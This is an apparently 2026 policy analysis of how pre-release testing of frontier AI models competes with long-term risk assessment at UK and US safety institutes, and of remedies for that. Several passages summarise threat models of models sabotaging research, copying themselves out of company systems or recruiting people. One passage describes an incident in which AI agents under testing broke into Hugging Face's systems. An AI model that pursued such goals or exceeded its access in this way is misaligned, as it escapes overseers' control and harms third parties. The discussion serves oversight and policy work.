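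Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services with a link to AISI's evaluation and told them to follow the security center's advice. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reports that the Bank of England and the Treasury planned a meeting on the danger to the financial sector. It quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying, "We've taken action based on our findings." By April 22, a financial industry group that the Bank convenes had declared the sector "prepared," according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

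This is strong evidence that officials read the test, but weaker evidence that it prevented harm. Kendall and Jarvis acknowledged that the steps they recommended were the same ones that protect against ordinary attacks, so they could have given this advice without the test. The financial group was judging its own industry. Nobody appears to have measured how many companies improved their defenses as a result.

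The test did add independent confirmation when the facts were in dispute. The Record reported that some researchers, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, warned that early claims could overstate the immediate threat. Epoch AI, a research group, published a review of the public evidence on June 11, eight weeks after the ministers' letter. It estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

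The letter also drew on long-term assessment. Ministers wrote that AI capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, and asked companies to plan for rapid increases over the next year. The four-month figure is probably a rounded version of AISI's 4.7-month estimate for hacking, which was still unpublished in April, so the institute's staff had probably briefed ministers privately. This is some of the best public evidence that ministers use AISI's long-term work, though it is hard to say whether the test or the trend persuaded them more.

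Mythos Preview was also an unusual model. The choice between testing and long-term work depends on the value of one more test, which is often lower than the value of the most famous test. When GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, defenders learned that a second company had reached this level, which was useful but less surprising. However, testers can't always tell beforehand which model will be unusual.

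### Dangers before a public release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025, argues that testing before release is the wrong main defense for the most powerful models. Such tests work well for cars and toys because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, and METR describes three ways this could happen:

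- Criminals or foreign governments could steal the model. This danger begins as soon as the model exists. A company can stop using a model, but someone can still steal it.
- Employees could misuse it in secret, for ideological or practical reasons.
- The model could pursue goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage research, copy itself out of the company's computers or persuade people to help it, possibly even during training.

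A test just before release comes too late for all of these. METR recommended earlier testing, forecasts of models' abilities before companies train them, better security and monitoring inside companies, and more openness about unreleased models. It called pre-release tests insufficient but probably still necessary, because they can prevent harms such as customers using a model for cybercrime.

The danger grows if companies keep their best models internal for longer. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* explains why some of these systems might never be released. A company could use them to automate its researchers' work and build better AI faster, without competitors or regulators seeing how.

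Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research and a co-author of that paper, made a stronger claim in July 2026. Axios quotes him as saying that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He expects a capable model with bad goals to do damage during training or during the company's own tests.

An incident that month gave him a real example. During testing, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The intrusion took place between May and July, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes it as a case in which a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it came together outside a laboratory.

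The breach shows that METR's concern was justified, but Hobbhahn's claim goes beyond the evidence. Release still matters despite one serious incident before it, because criminals already use public models to help with cyberattacks. The UN panel also thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic security practices. Better security might have stopped the breach without any new forecast or threat model.

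Not every argument against pre-release tests favors long-term assessment. A government body that tested models earlier in development might catch more of these dangers and still have no more time for long-term assessment. The strongest case for long-term assessment here concerns theft and internal misuse, because testers can measure what a model can do without learning who might steal it or how.

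Delaying a model's release after a test could even make the problem worse. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively suggests that such delays widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can see. If so, a government that relies on tests to delay releases will need to know more about what happens inside the companies during the delay.

### Risks that no single test can show

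Some dangers appear only after release. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, written when AISI was still the AI Safety Institute, points out that people can connect a model to new tools or train it further after it has passed its tests, and that researchers had removed one model's safeguards for as little as $200. Government staff could test some of these changes in advance, but they cannot try everything that millions of users will do.

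Other dangers come from many systems acting together. AI agents that each behave well on their own might misunderstand one another, compete destructively or collude. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that tests of single agents cannot detect these risks. It recommends evaluating the whole system, including the tools, users and surroundings. A pre-release tester could test several copies of a new model together, but would still know little about how they would behave among other companies' agents.

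Slow changes in society are even harder to test for. The panel compares two studies of AI and jobs. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 percent relative to others. A Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The studies may differ in other ways, but a test of the models people were using would have given the same result in both countries. Researchers have to study employers, workers and institutions, often for years, to explain the difference.

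### Preparation that takes years

A test result that arrives days before a release is useful for anything people can do in days. A company can install security updates or restrict access to an important system. It takes much longer to train security specialists, replace old hospital computers or pass a law. When Kendall and Jarvis wrote to businesses, Parliament was still considering a bill to protect critical services against cyberattacks, and the government had not yet published its National Cyber Action Plan.

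Suppose a protective measure takes P days to put in place, and officials get W days of warning before a dangerous model becomes available. If P is greater than W, people are exposed for:

P − W days

If a test gives a week's warning before a release, a company that needs three days to install an update will be ready, but a hospital that needs two years to replace its computers will be exposed for 723 days after the release. The hospital would be exposed for only 365 days if a forecast led it to start a year before the release. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why tests and forecasts help with different kinds of preparation.

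Restricting a release also gives defenders more time. According to AI Futures Notes, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for at least four months. But the company did this voluntarily, so governments cannot count on such a delay again.

Defenses that take years to build also have to be designed for future models. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every eight months, it will grow eightfold during a two-year project. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow about 34-fold. Neither trend is certain to continue, but the difference could determine whether the new defenses are good enough when they are finished. Planners cannot tell from a test of today's model which trend to prepare for.

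Starting early can be worthwhile even though forecasts are often wrong and unnecessary preparation costs money. If a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of H, it makes sense to start when the probability of needing it is greater than C/H, assuming the measure works and waiting would make it too late. By this rule, a £10 million program to prevent a £100 million loss is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 10 percent. A threat model helps officials estimate that chance, but the estimate is useful only if they trust it enough to spend the money.

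Governments may not prepare for a risk even when they have early warning of it. According to IFP, the US government had more than a year of warning that AI was approaching the ability to carry out large cyberattacks, but was largely unprepared for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an impromptu meeting. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still didn't have access to Mythos weeks after its release.

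This weakens the fifth premise, because another report might have had the same result. IFP, which wants a much larger budget for CAISI, thinks the problem was that the government had too few experts to turn general warnings into plans. If IFP is right, a body that produced more public reports but had no time to brief officials would not have helped much.

### Who else does this work

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) covers much of the same ground as AISI's long-term work. It brings together the published evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It also discusses risks to the labor market and how AI might develop by 2030, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of the report's advisory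 panel.

The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The writers soon decided that one report a year was too slow, as *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) explains. They published two shorter updates between the full reports. The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covers technical safeguards and risk management.

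This report is a good substitute for a government body's own review of the science. It is less useful to a minister choosing between two programs, because it makes no policy recommendations. AISI houses the report's secretariat, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development. If testing drew away the staff who support the report, both AISI's own long-term work and one of the main substitutes for it could suffer.

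The UN panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has a wider membership and a broader subject. Its members serve for three years from February 2026, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information center in Washington. It published a preliminary report on July 1 and its brief on the Hugging Face breach on September 21. Its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. So the panel can respond to a major incident within a few months, but its comprehensive assessments take about a year.

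The panel faces political limits that AISI does not. The General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel*, 2026). Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that such panels lose authority if they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. The panel also cannot cover military AI, including the military side of chemical and biological risks, and it avoids telling governments which policies to adopt. Filling many of the gaps it lists, such as how likely terrorists are to use AI to start a pandemic, would require new research, not only a review of existing evidence.

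METR and Epoch AI are better substitutes for trend studies. AISI used METR's results on software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to its own figure for hacking. If AISI stopped publishing trend studies, officials could still learn roughly how fast AI was improving at this kind of work.

Epoch AI publishes analyses as questions arise, and its review of Mythos covered more than test scores. It found that the number of serious software flaws reported by 21 major organizations was 142 percent above their 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But it could not tell how much of this increase came from a better model and how much from heavier spending on the search. In curl, a very thoroughly checked program, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. A body busy with the next model might not have time for this kind of follow-up.

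Neither organization is fully independent of government testing. Epoch AI's index of hacking ability used AISI's published results, some of which Epoch's staff had to read off charts. The index left out Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower because AISI had not published the model's average score. METR gets some early access to models, but developers grant it voluntarily. Neither group has a duty to brief ministers. Their work can replace some of AISI's long-term output only while someone keeps producing the data.

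Unlike these groups, intelligence agencies have secret information and a duty to advise. They can study foreign AI projects and may already produce long-term assessments, but outsiders cannot see how many or how good. IFP describes a shortage of technical experts across the US government and says briefings to policymakers on frontier AI are infrequent and usually general. Its plan for CAISI to help intelligence agencies suggests the agencies cannot easily do this work alone.

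### Questions without an outside answer

Losing long-term assessment would therefore matter least for general trends and reviews of published science. It would matter more for questions that need secret information or a government decision, and none of the outside groups appears able to take on those questions.

One such question is how an attack on a country's own systems would unfold. IFP asks, for example, whether the AI already in the US government's classified networks has weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. An outside researcher could write a general threat model but would not know how those networks work.

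Another is what developers do with models they have not released. An outside group can warn that a company's staff might misuse a model or that spies might steal it, but judging how likely this is requires confidential information about who uses the model and how well the company protects it. AISI and CAISI have no legal right to this information either, but they can offer companies classified advice in return for it and compare what several companies tell them.

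Answering questions about foreign AI programs and military uses also requires a government body. The UN panel is not allowed to assess military AI, and Epoch AI relies on public evidence, which reveals little about secret projects. Intelligence agencies could answer these questions if they had enough people who understood frontier models, but AISI and CAISI rely on the same specialists to test models.

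Finally, someone has to advise ministers on which slow preparations to begin, given the country's budget and the other dangers it faces. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel deliberately leave this choice to governments. METR and Epoch AI can publish advice, but they do not know a government's confidential plans or the weaknesses it most needs to fix.

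## Possible remedies

Governments could protect long-term assessment by reserving staff for it, having other organisations run some of the tests, slowing the arrival of new models or spending more. No AI institute appears to have tried any of these and measured the effect on its long-term work. Predictions about their effects are therefore based on how the institutes operate and what happened at older agencies.

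### Reserving staff and money

Ring-fencing means reserving staff or money for one task so that managers cannot move them to another. It addresses the second and third premises, because pre-release testing and long-term risk assessment would no longer share staff, and a manager whose test was running late could not borrow the reserved staff. The WMD Commission proposed something similar for intelligence analysts, but no published plan for AISI or CAISI appears to include ring-fencing.

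Reserving staff for long-term work would make tests shallower in busy periods. Suppose a hypothetical body has 100 testers, who together work 4,400 person-weeks a year, and developers send it 40 models. If everyone tests, each model gets 110 person-weeks and long-term work gets none. If the body reserves 20 people, long-term work gets 880 person-weeks and each model gets 88, a fifth less. At CAISI, five reserved employees would cost about $1.75 million a year at IFP's rate, or 17.5 percent of the $10 million that Congress appropriated for 2026.

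The White House's 2027 budget request combines funding for CAISI's rapid tests and its assessments of AI progress in a single sum. To reserve money for the assessments, Congress would have to set a minimum for them.

A team reserved for long-term risk assessment can still fail. Ministers may fill its time with requests for quick briefs, or a new director may close it, as happened to the intelligence agencies' long-range unit. Reserving staff can also be too rigid, because a director may need every biologist or hacking expert after a serious incident. Letting the director borrow reserved staff for a few weeks, with a written explanation to ministers, would leave some room for emergencies and make frequent borrowing visible.

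### A yearly assessment required by law

One possible remedy is a legal deadline for long-term work. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would require CAISI's director to report to two congressional committees within 90 days of each presidential budget. The report would cover trends in computing, energy, chips and skilled labor; international competition; and security-relevant capabilities that AI systems already have or "are plausibly expected to possess in the upcoming years". The director would also have an ongoing duty to monitor AI progress toward important milestones.

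Requiring a report to Congress would give long-term risk assessment a deadline. This follows from the third premise, that managers put work with a deadline first. Congress would notice a missing report, much as a developer notices a late test. The requirement would also give CAISI a clear mandate for work it has never published, so it could help even if testing isn't the reason for the gap.

The requirement's main drawback is the staff time it would take, and it could produce little of value. Staff could meet the deadline by putting new figures into last year's text. Monitoring progress is also only one of 27 duties that the draft lists for the director. Other duties, such as detecting AI-generated content and listing occupations for training, could take time away from long-term assessment, as tests do now.

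The draft assigns some work on systemic risk to other agencies, where model releases would not interrupt it. According to Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft, the Labor Department would run a hub for research on AI and work, which would do regular scenario planning. The department would forecast employment in at least 15 occupations two, four and eight years ahead. For each forecast, it would publish a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile and later check its accuracy. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 60 percent of outcomes should fall inside the ranges.

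Scores like these would make long-term work easier to measure, which would weaken the incentive problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. They suit questions with a numerical answer, but nobody could score a threat model of an AI-assisted pandemic in the same way, and a good one might help prevent the event it describes.

### Choosing which models get a full test

A testing body could reduce its workload by testing most models lightly and only a few fully. AISI's tiered pilot worked this way in principle. This remedy addresses the first premise, the growth in demand.

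Suppose a full test takes 120 person-weeks and a light one 20, both invented figures. Full tests of 40 models need 4,800 person-weeks. If only ten models get the full test, the total is

10 × 120 + 30 × 20 = 1,800 person-weeks,

which saves 3,000.

The rule needs a trigger, such as a large jump in the automated scores or a new ability to act without supervision. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would require officials to define, within 180 days, which changes to a model are "substantial" enough to trigger a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A testing body could use a similar definition to decide when an updated model needs more than a light test.

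The danger is that a model that needs a full test will pass the light one. If 5 of the 40 models need a full test and the light tests catch each of them 80 percent of the time, the body will miss one a year on average. It could estimate its error rate by giving full tests to a few models chosen at random from those that passed. Developers might also learn what triggers a full test and avoid it by releasing models in small steps that stay below the triggers.

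### Automating routine tests

Automation reduces the staff time each test takes, so it eases the competition for staff between pre-release testing and long-term risk assessment. AISI is already building tools for this. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay from early in Trump's second term, predicted that AI systems would build more of the evaluations and make them cheaper.

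Some of the work is hard to automate, such as finding the setup that brings out a model's best performance. As IFP explains, testers also have to check whether a model solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Agents running unattended can also cause damage, as AISI's 2026 incident showed.

The time saved by automating tests may not go to long-term assessment. If automation halves the work per test and the body then tests twice as many models, no time is left over. Automation would therefore do more for long-term work if managers also reserved resources for that work or limited the number of tests.

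### Licensed outside auditors

Obernolte and Trahan propose that private auditors, called independent verification organizations, check the largest developers. Under the Great American draft, CAISI would license the auditors, and every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one. The FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license the auditors, and it would cover fewer companies. A developer would need an auditor only if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

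The auditors would judge whether a developer's safety rules and practices reduce catastrophic risk enough, including the risk from models it uses only internally. They would report at least every six months, even if the developer had released nothing. If an auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill.

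King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising bill so far on frontier AI risks, partly because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which advocates independent verification, likes that auditors would compete to improve their methods and could lose their licenses for poor work.

The system would move some checks out of government, but it might not relieve government testers much. An audit of a company's practices does not replace a test of a new model's hacking ability. Officials would also have to write the licensing rules and read the reports. Under the Great American draft, that work would fall to CAISI, where it could compete with long-term studies, as enforcement probably does at the EU AI Office. But CAISI would also see reports from several companies and could look for weaknesses the companies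 share. The draft directs it to make recommendations based on patterns across audits.

Conflicts of interest are the most obvious weakness, because developers would choose their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act contains several protections:

- Auditors must show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose where their money comes from.
- An auditor loses its license if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix.
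- Congress's audit agency reports every year on whether the auditors are still independent.

The license rule gives auditors a good reason to report problems. But few companies are large enough to need an auditor, so losing one client could seriously hurt an auditor's business, and a developer could still look for the most lenient firm. The Great American draft has weaker incentives. Transformer points out that under this draft, people who suffer losses from a model could not sue its auditor, and developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

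The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal under which developers would not pay their assessors. Government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would act as outside assessors for the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. Their contracts restrict outside work, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision. According to the proposal, an extra assessor adds time and cost. Taxpayers would fund the work.

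Any of these arrangements could weaken the government's own expertise. Officials who stop testing models may become unable to tell a good audit from a bad one. Their threat models could also get worse if they lack firsthand knowledge of current systems. A government could limit this loss by repeating a sample of the auditors' tests itself.

### Sharing tests between countries

National institutes could divide tests among themselves instead of each examining the same model. AISI and CAISI already have an agreement to share research and testing, according to Transformer. Several other national institutes use AISI's testing software, Inspect, which makes sharing easier.

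Suppose two institutes each spend 120 person-weeks testing a model, or 240 in total. If each instead tests for half the risks in 60 person-weeks and spends another 20 checking the other's results, the total falls to 160. Each institute saves a third of its time and still knows something about the whole test.

However, two full tests are more likely than one to catch a mistake. AISI's reported findings on models that CAISI also examined suggest that a second tester can be useful. Sharing tests also depends on politics. If Britain had relied on an American partner for half of each test during its dispute with the White House in September 2026, a request to CAISI could have left it without those results, even for models its own staff could still access.

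### Minimum test windows

A minimum period for pre-release testing would make the tests less urgent. The 20 business days in the EU's code of practice could serve as a model, whereas the 30 days in Executive Order 14409 are only a maximum.

Longer windows would make tests better without necessarily helping long-term assessment. The average number of windows open at once is

N = λW,

where λ is the number of models a year and W is the length of each window in years. With 40 models a year, the average is about 0.8 for one-week windows and 3.1 for four-week windows. If managers keep 15 people on every open test, testing takes up about 12 people on average in the first case and 46 in the second. To avoid this, they would have to limit the hours spent on each test and use the longer window to spread them out. Staff would then have fewer emergencies, and the total work would stay the same.

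Minimum testing windows also delay products that may be useful, including tools that help companies defend against hackers, and could widen the gap between internal and public models. A voluntary minimum might not last long, because a company racing a competitor has a strong reason to ignore it.

### Access during training

Testers could instead examine a model several times while the developer is still building it. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI offered to help the industry agree on good practice, which could later inform technical standards, but said it did not want to mandate requirements.

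Early access would let a government body do some of its testing on its own timetable. Officials could also examine models that may never be released to the public, which would help them model the threats of theft and internal misuse. But testing an unfinished model three times could take longer than testing the finished one once, and developers would have to trust outsiders with some of their most valuable secrets.

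Regular reports from developers would take less of the testers' time. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would normally send the Under Secretary a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Analysts could compare these summaries over time without testing anything, but would have to rely on the companies' honesty.

### Amodei's proposed wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more ambitious proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause.

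A sixty-day wait would probably allow enough time for even the longest tests in AISI's scheme. It would also come before the internal use that worries METR and Apollo Research.

The effect on the number of tests is less certain. A company that builds a much stronger model every 180 days would build 25 to 33 percent fewer of them if the wait added its full length to that cycle. If its engineers used the wait for other necessary work, the schedule might hardly change. In either case, smaller updates would probably continue, and they make up many of the releases that testers must handle.

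The most direct objection to a waiting period is that it delays releases. In CAISI's July assessment, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 roughly matched a six-month-old American one. A wait of 60 to 90 days that applied only to American developers could use up a third to a half of a six-month lead, and the wait would recur with every new generation of models. An international agreement would reduce this disadvantage, but governments would need a way to verify compliance.

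David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. Large developers can pay auditors and withstand long waits more easily than new rivals can, so they may benefit from rules that burden everyone. High thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act address part of this objection by exempting smaller companies from the most expensive duties, but they do not stop the largest developers from influencing how officials write the rules.

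### More money for CAISI

A bigger budget would ease the staff shortage, whatever its cause. One of the two main proposals in Congress would provide five times as much funding as the other, and neither had become law as of its last known action.

| Proposal | What it would do | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for 2027–2029, plus fees from auditors and large developers | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
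| AI Security and Innovation Act | Authorize $20 million a year for CAISI for 2027–2032 | House Science Committee approved it on June 25, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Create an Under Secretary for AI Security and license auditors | Referred to two House committees on July 23, 2026 |

The committee unanimously approved the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte, its sponsor, called the bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Transformer explains that a procedural rule prevents bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which at the time was $20 million.

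At IFP's rate, $20 million would pay for at most 57 people and $100 million for 285, with nothing left for computing. The bill would authorize less than the $27 million the White House requested for 2027, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money after authorizing it.

IFP suggests some sources of funding that need no new law. NIST's laboratory account is about $1.1 billion, and roughly 70 percent of it is flexible. Raising CAISI's funding from $27 million to the $84 million that IFP recommends would take about 7 percent of the flexible part, leaving less for other laboratories. Other agencies could also buy evaluations from CAISI, but that money would pay for tests, and running them might leave CAISI's staff even less time for other work.

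The fees in the Great American draft resemble the FDA's, but CAISI could spend them on any of its listed duties, including monitoring trends. The FDA at first could not spend its fees on the safety of approved drugs. Officials would set CAISI's fees by regulation, which would give developers less leverage than drug companies have in the negotiations that shape the FDA's program every five years. Even so, CAISI would have some reason to keep developers satisfied if it depended on their fees.

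### Legal status and a new home

The Trump administration can change CAISI's tasks without asking Congress, because no law defines them. Both the AI Security and Innovation Act and the Great American draft would establish the center in law. A Senate bill would do the same, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. Legal status would make the center harder to abolish and might help it recruit. The Great American draft would protect it for only three years, after which the section establishing the center expires.

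That draft would also address the center's lack of influence. The director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This is relevant to the fifth premise because a study matters more if senior officials read it, though they would not have to follow its advice.

Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the center out of NIST, or even to the Energy, State or Defense departments. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national security resources and a computing agreement with AI companies. The House Science Committee's text (2026) would keep the center in NIST and allow but not require the Commerce secretary to study a transfer. A move would take staff time, and a security department might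 want more quick tests for its own operations.

Giving the government more authority over AI models could increase the pressure to test them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. The developer could demand a rapid hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. Officials would therefore need strong evidence quickly, and government testers would be an obvious source.

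The bills' prospects are poor in the current Congress. The Great American draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, which most Democrats thought too broad, according to Transformer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act would block a narrower set of state laws, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since its referral to committee.

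Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then take the majority, according to Dille (2026) in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. A new House caucus on AI safety has 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans, but the White House still opposes regulating AI, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*.

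### Whether AISI should move beyond testing

Britain could also rely less on pre-release tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI has built its work around access it can't guarantee, as the interruption in September 2026 showed.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British industry that checks AI systems for customers. AISI would keep developing Inspect as a common tool and help set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify those firms. The government estimates that, with the right support, the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this role would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate.

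Another proposal is for AISI to lead research on neglected technical problems, together with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. One such problem is how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. This research could help with systemic risk, because when several systems cause harm together, investigators need to know which agents were involved.

The proposals mainly make AISI less dependent on developers and on Washington. That is a separate problem from testing crowding out long-term risk assessment, and most of the proposed work is not long-term risk assessment. If AISI moved staff from testing to product certification, it might produce no more threat models than before. Certified firms could eventually take over some routine tests, but AISI would have to do a lot of work first.

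Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, thinks that testing is not enough and that countries must build up their defenses, according to Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*. Countries should use long-term risk assessment to decide which defenses to build first.

One argument for keeping testing at the center is that only a government can do some of it well. Hyperdimensional argues that measuring whether AI could help someone cause a catastrophe is plainly a government function. The American institute already had skilled staff and agreements with developers, which would be hard to rebuild. The essay would leave most ordinary commercial tests, such as whether a hospital's record-keeping system is reliable, to private evaluators, with the institute providing tools and guidelines.

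Testing also gives AISI much of the data for its trend studies, and developers have more reason to share secrets with a body that finds faults in their models. A large cut in testing could therefore reduce long-term work too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's case is strongest if access is likely to be cut off again. If access is secure, AISI could gain more by limiting the number of full tests and reserving some staff for long-term work than by giving up its main source of evidence.

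### Which remedies help in any case

Some remedies are useful only if testing really displaces long-term work, while others would also help with underfunding, a narrow mandate or weak influence.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Would it help if crowding out is not the main problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-fenced staff and money | Managers move people to urgent tests | Partly; it also protects against other urgent requests |
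| Required yearly assessment | Long-term work has no deadline or clear mandate | Yes |
| Rules for choosing full tests | Too many models to test | Only by saving money and staff time |
| Automated routine tests | Each test takes too many staff | Yes, if managers use the time for long-term work |
| Licensed outside auditors | Government has to check developers itself | Yes for oversight; little for long-term studies |
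| Test-sharing between institutes | Countries duplicate tests | Only by saving money and staff time |
| Minimum test windows | Testers have to rush | Yes for the quality of tests; little for long-term studies |
| Access during training | Testers see models too late | Yes; it reveals risks inside companies |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Stronger models arrive too quickly | Yes; it gives testers and defenders more time |
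| Larger budget for CAISI | Too few staff for all its tasks | Yes |
| Legal status or a new home for CAISI | Unstable mandate and little influence | Yes, if the law includes long-term work |
| Broader role for AISI | Dependence on voluntary access | Yes for its independence; long-term studies would need their own staff |
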